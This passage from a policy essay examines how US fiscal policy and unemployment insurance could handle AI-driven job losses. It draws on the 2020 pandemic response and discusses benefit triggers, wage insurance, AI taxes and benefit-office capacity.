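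Sometimes announcing a program was enough. On March 23, 2020, the Fed said it would buy corporate bonds, and large companies were able to borrow again weeks before it bought any. It eventually bought about $14 billion of a possible $750 billion. Helping medium-sized firms was much harder. The Fed's Main Street program did not open until the summer and lent only $17.5 billion of a possible $600 billion, because a bank had to examine each borrower first. Benefit offices also had to check applicants individually, and they had millions of claims.

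### Five months without a deal

The agreement in Congress lasted about four months. When the $600 supplement expired at the end of July, unemployment was still above 10 percent. A $400 compromise was under discussion in early August, but key White House negotiators left for vacation, according to Evermore. On August 8 President Trump ordered a substitute of $300 a week from federal disaster funds and $100 from the states. The states had no money for their share, so the administration let them count benefits they were already paying toward it. The substitute covered six weeks at most.

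By October the negotiators disagreed mainly about how much to spend. The House had passed a $2.2 trillion bill, the administration offered $1.8 trillion, and Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell wanted about $500 billion. In late December they settled on roughly $900 billion. The programs for the self-employed and for extra weeks of benefits had expired the day before the president signed the bill, and payments paused while states reprogrammed their computers.

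The delay hurt people who had been coping. The JPMorgan Chase Institute, which studies the bank's customer accounts, found that in August 2020 people on unemployment benefits cut their spending by 14 percent and used two-thirds of the extra savings they had built up since March.

Emergency programs can shrink as suddenly as they grow. Congress passed the next extension in March 2021, days before benefits would have run out again. In May, Montana announced that it would leave the programs early, and about half the states did the same.

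### What $5 trillion bought

The relief laws of 2020 and 2021 cost about $5 trillion. The recession lasted two months, the shortest on record. Poverty, by the Census Bureau measure that counts government aid, fell from 11.8 percent in 2019 to 7.8 percent in 2021. It rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, after most of the aid had ended, so the aid probably explains most of the earlier fall.

Much of the Paycheck Protection Program's money went to people who didn't need it. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23 to 34 percent went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders. Congress had no quick way to tell which firms were in trouble, so it offered loans to nearly all small businesses.

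The spending also contributed to inflation. Òscar Jordà's team at the San Francisco Fed compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated that government support had added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021, when the rate was 7 percent. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early rise to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods. These explanations overlap, because households with extra money bought more of the goods that were scarce.

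The $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan of March 2021 probably did the most to raise prices. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had warned that it would put about $150 billion a month into an economy with a monthly shortfall of at most a third of that. Many Democrats believed that the 2009 stimulus had been too small and didn't want to repeat the mistake, so even when governments improvise, they can base the size of their response on the previous crisis.

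### Would Congress act as fast for AI?

Congress acted quickly in 2020 because everyone could see why restaurants had closed, and few people blamed workers for losing their jobs. The government could also borrow for ten years at less than 1 percent, and lawmakers expected the emergency to end within months. A sudden AI shock might have most of these advantages. If a cyberattack on an AI provider shut down thousands of firms, Congress could copy much of the CARES Act.

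In the slow and fast cases, layoffs would come firm by firm, alongside others that had nothing to do with AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) says that establishing whether AI had cost a particular worker a job would be especially hard. Unemployment insurance avoids this problem because laid-off workers can qualify whatever the firm's reason, but lawmakers can't avoid it as easily when deciding whether there is an emergency.

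The losses would also be uneven. Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million factory jobs, and the program meant for those workers stayed small until Congress let it expire. Job losses from AI may get more attention because AI threatens well-paid workers in most large cities. Dynan and colleagues expect faster disruption to increase public pressure for help, so Congress would probably act sooner in the fast case than in the slow one. A hiring slump might not become urgent in any single week.

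In a long slump, Congress has to keep renewing emergency unemployment benefits, and it may stop while many people still need them. Congress first added weeks of benefits in mid-2008, about seven months after the recession began. It let the program lapse for seven weeks in 2010 and ended it in December 2013, cutting off 1.3 million people when more than a third of unemployed Americans had been out of work for over six months. In 2020 and 2021, Congress passed three laws to keep emergency benefits going for a year and a half. In the slow case, displacement stays above half its peak rate for almost twelve years. At the 2020–21 pace, Congress would have to pass about two dozen laws to keep benefits going that long.

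Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, while Trump remains president. A divided government can still respond fast, as it did in September 2008 and March 2020, but division makes it harder to agree on how much aid to provide and for how long. Democrats could pass the March 2021 extension without Republican votes only because they held the presidency and both houses.

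Congress does not seem to be preparing. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of lawmakers grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. Their immediate task is to agree on ordinary government funding by December 11 (Rainey, 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*).

### Borrowing at 5 percent

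The federal government starts from a weaker fiscal position than it did before the pandemic. Its fiscal 2026 deficit was $1.99 trillion, the third largest ever, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The two larger deficits, in 2020 and 2021, financed pandemic relief. Pringle's *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (2026) reports that the deficit has been this large as a share of GDP in only eight other years since 1946.

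| | Before the CARES Act | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal debt held by the public | 79% of GDP | 100% of GDP |
| Yearly deficit | 4.6% of GDP | 6.2% of GDP |
| Yearly interest | 1.8% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Ten-year borrowing rate | about 0.8% | 5.06% |

The 2026 budget figures are estimates from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). The borrowing rate is for early December and comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026). Borrowing $2.2 trillion cost less than $20 billion a year in interest at the rate of late March 2020 and would cost $111 billion a year at 5.06 percent. Even without an AI shock, CBO (2026) projects that debt will reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036, above the record of 106 percent set in 1946.

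Nobody knows how much more investors would lend to governments in a crisis. In most recessions, they buy Treasury bonds for safety and the Fed cuts rates, so government borrowing gets cheaper. The savings could come quickly, because the Treasury has been replacing long-term debt with short-term debt that it must refinance often. But if AI raised unemployment while inflation stayed high, rates might not fall, and refinancing would remain expensive. A JPMorgan researcher quoted by Pringle compared the Treasury's strategy to "paying your mortgage with your credit card". With inflation high, the Fed would also hesitate to buy bonds on the scale it did in 2020.

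Even so, the government could probably afford to help displaced workers in the fast case. The middle estimate for extra regular benefits is $95 billion a year at the peak. A $600 weekly supplement for the roughly 5.6 million people claiming benefits at that point would add $174 billion. Together, these would equal 0.8 percent of GDP, far less than Congress spent in 2020. Paying that for several years, on top of an already large deficit, would be harder.

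### When pay becomes profit

Tax revenue might also weaken as AI replaces workers. Individual income and payroll taxes brought in 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND. The share from wages is somewhat smaller, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends and business profits.

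Profits are taxed at lower rates than high salaries. The top rate is 37 percent on wages, compared with 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Wages are also subject to payroll taxes.

An unmarried worker who earns $100,000 pays about $13,000 in federal income tax, and the worker and employer together pay $15,300 in payroll taxes, for a total of roughly $28,500. If the employer replaces the worker with AI that costs $40,000, its profit rises by about $67,650, on which it pays $14,200 in tax. The government therefore loses about half the revenue, although taxes on the AI supplier and the employer's shareholders may offset some of the loss. If competition forces the employer to pass its savings on to customers, there may be no extra profit to tax.

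Total tax revenue would probably still grow. The think tank ITIF (2026), which generally favors new technology, calculates that labor's share of national income would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in one year before tax revenue fell. At the peak of the fast case, AI displaces 8.75 percent of workers in a year. If those workers earned average pay, none found another job that year, and all their pay became profit, labor's share would fall by almost exactly five points. Many would find work, so a fall in revenue looks unlikely unless AI also caused a recession.

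But the extra tax revenue from AI may be too small to pay for generous aid. The Yale Budget Lab projects that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion a year to federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if wages kept their present share of income. Congress could raise more by shifting some of the tax burden to capital, and may well try if AI is taking people's jobs, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

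Over a longer period, faster growth could improve the budget much more. Dynan and colleagues start from a projection that debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in thirty years, and estimate how AI would change that figure if Congress passed no new policies.

| AI's effects over thirty years | Debt compared with the projection, in points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Faster growth raises all incomes in proportion | 39 lower |
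| The same growth, but only the richest fifth gain | 49 lower |
| Twice the productivity boost and major job losses, with all gains going to owners of capital | 49 lower |
| The same, but the richest fifth gain through both wages and capital | 94 lower |

Debt falls more when the gains go to the richest fifth because they pay higher tax rates, but most of that extra reduction disappears when the gains come as profits. The estimates are probably optimistic. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from assuming that federal spending would grow more slowly than the economy, but Congress has usually let many programs grow as fast as the economy. The estimates also leave out any new help for displaced workers, who would need it long before the thirty years were over.

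### Forty-eight days of state reserves

States have to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so they save for bad years in rainy day funds, which are separate from their unemployment trust funds. The rainy day funds held $174.2 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reserves & Balances* (2026). The median state could have run on its fund for 47.8 days, down from a record 54.5 a year earlier. Wyoming had enough for 320 days, while New Jersey's fund was empty.

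States often base these savings on how much their revenue has swung in the past. Wyoming saves heavily because it depends on taxes on oil, gas and coal. Maryland sets aside some or all of a volatile part of its income tax revenue when that part exceeds the ten-year average. A state that taxes office workers' steady salaries has seen smaller swings, so by that measure it has less reason to save, although AI could hit its revenue especially hard.

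The median fund holds 13.1 percent of a year's spending, enough to cover the first year of a revenue shortfall like the one from the 2007–09 recession but none of the second. The National Association of State Budget Officers' *Spring 2025 Fiscal Survey* (2025) shows that state general fund revenue, which normally grows by about 5.4 percent a year, fell 8.0 percent in fiscal 2009 and another 2.5 percent in 2010. That left revenue 13 percent below its usual path in the first year and 19 percent below in the second.

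Congress can send states money, but it sent too little after the 2008 crisis and too much after 2020. After 2008, its aid ran out early, and state and local governments cut roughly 700,000 jobs over five years. After 2020, federal aid and recovering tax revenue raised states' leftover budget balances from $33 billion to $254 billion in three years. Congress is now shifting some of the cost of Medicaid and food aid onto the states.

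Pew warns that reserves can't close a lasting gap between revenue and spending. If AI left a state's revenue 5 percent short every year, the median reserve fund would last about two and a half years. The state would then have to raise taxes or cut services while its residents were still losing jobs.

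## Which changes would help institutions meet larger shocks?

Congress could pass one law now that lengthens unemployment benefits whenever unemployment rises, instead of voting repeatedly to renew emergency benefits. That would remove the wait for a vote, but benefit offices would still need staff, states would still need money, and some workers would need a different kind of help.

### Benefits that lengthen automatically

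Senate Democrats proposed such a law, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, in October 2026. It comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, and its co-sponsors include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would also set minimum standards for regular benefits, create a "jobseeker's allowance" for gig workers and others the system leaves out, and pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after AI displaces them.

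The U.S. Senate draft would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits, more than twice what Florida offers now. The weekly payment would be at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly earnings in the best recent quarter, up to a state cap. The cap would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. For example, a state with an average wage of $1,200 a week would need a cap of at least $800. Mississippi's cap is now $235.

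CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported that a new bill would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped, and Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, gave the threshold as 8.5 percent. The true total is probably higher than 52 weeks, because in Wyden's previous version, which the new bill expands, the 52 weeks came on top of the regular 26. Blake also mentions up to 26 weeks of support during retraining, and a report that income support could last two years, which matches the sum of 26, 52 and 26 weeks.

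The Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) lists the thresholds in that earlier version.

| Unemployment rate, averaged over three months | Extra weeks of benefits |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

The federal government would pay for all the extra weeks, so states with weak funds would have no reason to avoid them. The 2025 version drops the comparison with earlier years, a test that can end the extra weeks while unemployment is still high. It also counts people on extended benefits in the insured unemployment rate. Leaving them out helped end Extended Benefits too soon in 2020.

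### Level or change?

A threshold such as 5.5 percent responds to the level of unemployment. The 2025 version also has a trigger that responds to change, based on a rule that the economist Claudia Sahm published in 2019. Sahm wanted the government to send people money early in a recession, before anyone had officially declared one. The rule compares

latest three-month average unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

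and signals a recession when the difference reaches 0.5 percentage points. A rise of that size usually continues, because laid-off workers spend less and other firms then cut jobs too. Applied to past data, the rule catches every US recession since 1970 in its early months. In 2008 it would have started extra benefits several months before Congress did.

The two triggers behave very differently when AI causes the job losses. Suppose unemployment starts at 4 percent, rises and falls with displacement, and displaced workers take six months to find a job.

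| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Highest unemployment rate | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest rise in 12 months | 0.15 points | 1.6 points |
| Change trigger (0.5 points) | Never starts | Starts 3 years before the peak, stops a few months after it |
| Level trigger (5.5%) | Never starts | Starts 2¼ years before the peak, stops 2¼ years after it |
| Most extra weeks | None | 39 |

In the fast case, the change trigger would start the extra benefits about eight months earlier, when unemployment was only 4.8 percent. But it would stop them while unemployment was still above 8 percent, because the rate would no longer be rising quickly. The level trigger would keep them going, so it makes sense to have both.

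Neither trigger would start in the slow case. But if displaced workers took a year to find a job, unemployment would peak at 6.6 percent and the level trigger would stay on for about ten years. The change trigger still wouldn't start, because unemployment would never rise by more than 0.3 percentage points in a year.

AI job losses may not follow such a smooth curve, though. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If firms wait until sales fall to replace staff with AI, even slow adoption could produce sudden jumps in unemployment, which would set off the change trigger.

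A hiring slump could easily set off neither trigger. A half-point rise in the unemployment rate means 850,000 more unemployed people, and people count as unemployed only while they are looking for work. In the year to November 2026, the labor force shrank by 1 million people. If they had all stayed and looked for jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6 percent instead of 4.0. Many had retired or left the country, so weak hiring doesn't explain all of the decline.

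Even if a trigger did start extra weeks of benefits, they would not help graduates who never qualified for regular benefits. The allowance in the 2025 version would help them by paying $250 a week for 26 weeks to people looking for work, including a first job, who have little or no right to regular benefits. It would cost about $6 billion if a third of the high school and college graduates entering the labor market in a year collected it in full.

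### False alarms and longer unemployment

In July 2024 the Sahm rule signaled a recession, but none followed. Unemployment had risen partly because immigration was adding workers faster than firms were hiring. Extending unemployment benefits on a false signal like this would be fairly cheap. About 2.1 million people a year use up their regular benefits, and giving all of them 13 more weeks would cost at most $13 billion over a full year. The 2024 signal lasted only about three months, and the money would have gone to people who were out of work.

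The more serious objection is moral hazard, the risk that people do less to avoid or shorten a loss when they are insured against it. Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of available benefits lengthens the average spell of unemployment by about a fifth of a week or slightly less. At that rate, 52 more weeks would add about two months. The effect seems to be weaker when jobs are scarce. Jesse Rothstein found in 2011 that extending benefits to up to 99 weeks had raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and at least half of that came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up.

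Moral hazard would matter most if a trigger stayed on for ten years while jobs were available. In the fast case, the cost depends mainly on how hard it is to find a job. Assuming half of displaced workers collected the current average benefit, the extra weeks would cost about $27 billion in the peak year if job searches averaged six months and $73 billion if they averaged a year. The bill's higher weekly payments would raise both figures.

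In October, Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. Its prospects are better now that Democrats have won both houses, but Trump could veto it. His administration has proposed a stricter federal rule that would make people search for more jobs each week to qualify for unemployment benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*.

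### Insuring part of the old wage

Unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a job, even if it pays far less than the old one. Wage insurance starts at that point and makes up part of the difference. If a claims clerk who earned $60,000 takes a job at $44,000, a plan that covers half the loss would pay $8,000 a year. Payments usually last no more than two years.

The United States has tried this on a small scale. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance of up to about $10,000 over two years to workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid less than about $50,000. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people slightly too young to qualify with people just old enough. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike, so any sharp difference in outcomes at age 50 is probably due to the insurance.

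Workers who qualified for the program were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the next two years, and earned about $18,000 more over four years. Most of the gain came from starting work sooner. Hyman and coauthors calculated that higher tax payments and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the program's cost.

The wage insurance results may not carry over to AI. The study covers workers around 50, most of them from factories. It could not detect whether they took jobs that others would have got, as happened with job-search help in France. A Canadian randomized trial in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, offered displaced workers of all ages a more generous supplement and raised full-time employment by only a few percentage points. Wage insurance also doesn't help people who can't find a job.

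Still, it gives people a reason to search quickly, while longer benefits do the opposite. The think tank Third Way wants a federal version for mid- and late-career workers. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published in October 2026, proposes a related form of protection against disruption by AI. Litan has worked on the idea for decades. His 2005 plan with Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren would have covered half the loss, up to $10,000 a year for two years, at a cost of about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker.

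That price was based on ordinary numbers of displaced workers. If half of those displaced at the peak of the fast case found lower-paid work and received $5,000 a year for two years, the program would cost about $75 billion a year, or $440 for each person in the labor force. That is expensive, but most of these people would be working and paying taxes.

### Special aid for people displaced by AI

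Some economists want extra help specifically for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give them longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and permanent, the emphasis would shift to guaranteeing people an income. Limiting the extra help to workers displaced by AI keeps its cost down and may make voters more likely to support it. In an October poll that Blake cites, nearly 80 percent of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important.

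But someone would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Suppose an insurer with 200 claims handlers loses a client who brought in a quarter of its work, so it needs only 150. It also buys AI that lets each handler process 25 percent more claims, which reduces the number needed to 120, and it dismisses 80 people. If the lost client is counted first, AI accounts for 30 of the layoffs. If AI is counted first, it accounts for 40, because AI alone would have reduced the original 200 jobs to 160. None of the 80 can prove that AI caused their own dismissal.

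Firms' answers would also depend on the consequences. Managers would have a reason to report an AI layoff if doing so got their staff better benefits, but would deny one if it triggered a new tax. In March 2025 New York began asking employers filing notice of large layoffs whether automation was a cause. None said yes in roughly the first year, though employers nationwide blamed AI for about 55,000 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025.

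The Argument also warns against guessing who will need help. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiologists are now in greater demand than ever. Subsidies for radiologists based on that prediction would have gone to the wrong people. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise favors helping workers who lose a job for any reason.

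Six months of general aid may not be enough for an accountant whose occupation is disappearing. Governments could give longer support to people who have spent many years in a shrinking occupation, whether the cause is AI, imports or something else. Officials can check both conditions against records, so these seem a better basis for aid than the employer's explanation for a layoff. Since the 1990s, states have used statistical models to predict which claimants are likely to use up their benefits, and such models could help identify who needs longer support. However, they are based on data from past claimants, so their predictions might be slow to reflect new risks in a once-safe occupation.

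### More capacity in benefit offices

Longer benefits are of little use if the first payment takes months. To prepare offices for the fast case's peak of about 350,000 claims a week, Congress would have to raise their grants by two-thirds, or about $1.7 billion a year above the $2.5 billion that states received in fiscal 2019. The extra staff could work on appeals when claims were low, but Congress would have to keep paying for them in those years, which it has not done before.

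A reserve would be cheaper. States could keep a list of retired adjudicators and employees of other agencies, and train them for a few days each year. Federal law generally allows only public employees hired on merit to decide claims, so states can't simply bring in contractors. In 2020 Congress had to relax the hiring rules temporarily.

States could also share software. Mississippi, Maine and Connecticut already use a common system, which spreads the cost of each improvement. One federal system for all 53 programs would make emergency changes much easier, because programmers would write each one once. But 53 sets of rules are hard to combine, and one failure could stop payments everywhere. Large federal systems do fail, as the health insurance website did in 2013, when it barely worked at its opening.

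Better payroll records might help more. Britain built its furlough scheme on pay data that employers were already sending, and Australia used a similar system for its wage subsidies in 2020. If American employers reported wages every payday rather than every quarter, agencies could calculate benefits immediately and pay a supplement based on each person's wage instead of a flat $600. Small firms would need new software or a payroll company. The records would not cover the self-employed or show whether someone quit.

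*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) suggests that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions play a part in unemployment insurance in Belgium and several Nordic countries, and they could help people who now never apply for benefits. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so unions would first have to build most of the offices needed to do this.

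AI could speed up the processing of claims. In 2024 Nevada approved a Google system that drafts decisions on appeals for officials to check. Careful checking would reduce the time saved, but an official with hundreds of cases waiting may just approve the draft. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. When the state reviewed about 22,000 cases that no employee had checked, it found 93 percent of the accusations were wrong.

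Michigan's system was much cruder than current AI, and its worst fault was treating mismatched records as proof of fraud. But even a 1 percent error rate would affect 58,000 of the 5.8 million people who receive a first payment each year. Agencies could limit the harm by letting software approve simple claims but leaving every refusal to a person.

### Who should pay?

The simplest way to strengthen state unemployment funds is to tax more of each worker's wages. The federal minimum for the taxable wage base is $7,000, but it would be more than $23,000 today if it had kept up with prices since 1983. A low base also makes the tax a larger share of pay in low-paid jobs. At a 3 percent rate, an employer in California pays $210 a year for a part-time cashier earning $15,000 and the same for an engineer earning $150,000.

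The funds hold about $80 billion less than the cost of one bad year. Closing that gap over ten years would take $8 billion a year, or about $51 per covered worker. Raderman found that states with an indexed wage base have larger reserves, which supports the idea. Employers object that it makes people more expensive to hire when firms are already tempted to replace them with AI. Economists expect workers to bear much of the cost through lower pay.

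A payroll tax is also badly suited to a firm that replaces most of its staff. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that caps on employers' contributions let firms with many layoffs avoid the full cost. If a firm with 1,000 employees dismisses 600, and 300 of them collect $492 a week for 26 weeks, the fund pays out $3.8 million. Even at a top rate of 6 percent on the first $14,000 of wages, the firm pays only $336,000 a year for its remaining 400 workers, so the fund would need over eleven years to recover the money.

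Several Democrats would rather tax AI. Wyden's separate proposal would end some tax breaks for data centers and charge their operators an excise tax to help fund aid for workers. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes a House bill that would tax large AI companies either 2 percent of the value of tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3 percent of revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. Both rates would go up as unemployment rose above 5 percent, and the money would create jobs in construction, child care and elder care. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describes an "AI Horizon Fund", paid for by the industry, that would support training and a stronger safety net.

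Regular benefits for displaced workers could cost $95 billion in the peak year of the fast case. A tax on AI services at the starting rate of 3 percent would raise that much only if their revenue reached $3.2 trillion, about a tenth of US GDP. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) projects that the largest operators will spend roughly $700 billion on data centers this year, and a tax would have to take about 14 percent of that spending to raise the same amount. AI levies could therefore pay for training or better offices long before they could finance mass unemployment benefits.

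Revenue from AI taxes would tend to grow as AI spread. But the House bill's rates would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI, and a crash in AI investment would raise unemployment while shrinking the revenue. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* finds that tax experts across the political spectrum often raise concerns about neutrality, the principle that taxes shouldn't favor one kind of investment over another. The real-estate industry raises the same concern in Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026). Bill Gates, however, argues that the tax system already favors machines over people, so a tax on AI would make it more neutral.

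States should meet the present standard and rely on federal loans for the rest, which is much cheaper than saving enough for the fast case in advance. The fast case would add about $305 billion in benefits, and at a net cost of three cents per dollar, a reserve of that size would cost about $9 billion a year even if the shock never came.

### Planning backward from failure

Most stress tests check whether a bank would survive a recession. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since 2010.

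A benefit office could run a reverse stress test with simple arithmetic. Suppose it can decide 10,000 claims a week and its managers regard a six-week backlog, or 60,000 claims, as failure. If 12,000 claims arrive each week, the office fails after 30 weeks; at 15,000, it fails after 12. Without estimating how likely layoffs are, managers can then ask which local employers could cause 5,000 extra claims a week and whether new adjudicators could finish training within 12 weeks.

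That is the method's main advantage when past data are a poor guide, but it also means the test can't show how much protection is worth buying. Managers may also examine only the familiar ways to fail, out of many. An agency could therefore add a few fixed AI scenarios, as bank supervisors do with recessions. Running the slow and fast cases through each state's fund and staffing plan would cost almost nothing compared with the benefits at stake.

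Better data would give planners more time. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, according to Osmonbekov. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also calls for tracking disruption as it develops. Anthropic has an interest in solutions that let AI companies keep selling their products, but the need for better data is hard to dispute.

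Asking employers about AI has the weakness that New York discovered. It might be more useful to record each worker's occupation in the wage reports that firms already file. Officials could then see within months that, for example, insurers were hiring fewer young claims handlers, even if nobody had been laid off. The data wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, but a benefits office can prepare for more unemployment claims without that proof.

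### Slowing AI down

Governments could also try to reduce the shock itself. In March 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause data center construction until national safeguards protected workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* presents Wyden's data center tax as an alternative for Democrats who don't want a moratorium.

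The economic case is that displaced workers slow one another down, and firms have no reason to consider this harm when they decide how quickly to automate. Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax for such problems, a charge equal to the harm a decision does to others. If average earnings are $70,000, Levy Yeyati's estimates of that harm imply a tax of about $90,000 for each worker displaced at the peak of the slow case, and $32,000 for one displaced five years later. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) proposes letting firms avoid an automation tax by sharing the gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay.

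A tax on displacing workers with AI would need an official count of those workers, which no one knows how to produce. A tax on computing power is easier to collect but would also fall on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses. A moratorium on new data centers is even less targeted. Existing data centers would be unaffected and could do more work each year if AI needed less computing power for each task. Companies could also build abroad.

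Slowing AI would make everyone wait longer for cheaper services and better medicine, and American firms could lose customers, and eventually jobs, to foreign rivals that kept automating. Adding capacity to move workers into new jobs is at least partly a substitute for slowing AI, because in Levy Yeyati's model, doubling that capacity roughly halves the productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption.

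Requiring longer notice of layoffs would be a milder way to slow them. Federal law requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Extending this to six months would let people start looking for work while still on the payroll and help benefit offices estimate how many claims to expect. But firms would have to keep paying people they no longer needed, which might make them more reluctant to hire.

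### If planners prepare for the wrong shock

Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, doubt that government can help much with any of this. They argue that earlier programs did little for workers changing jobs, raised costs for everyone else and could "idle millions of workers". The 2012 trial partly supports them, since it found no detectable gain from retraining vouchers. But the same trial found that help from staff raised earnings, and wage insurance got people back to work sooner. Both results support choosing programs carefully rather than having none.

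The skeptics are right that a program built for one forecast can become expensive and useless. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner consider policies that work in many different scenarios especially valuable. Automatic triggers are one example, because the extra weeks of benefits cost nothing until unemployment rises. Frequent payroll records are another, because they would help after a pandemic, a financial crash or a cyberattack. A permanent agency for certifying AI layoffs would be useful only if AI were the main cause. A moratorium on data centers would impose costs from the first day, whether or not a shock was coming.
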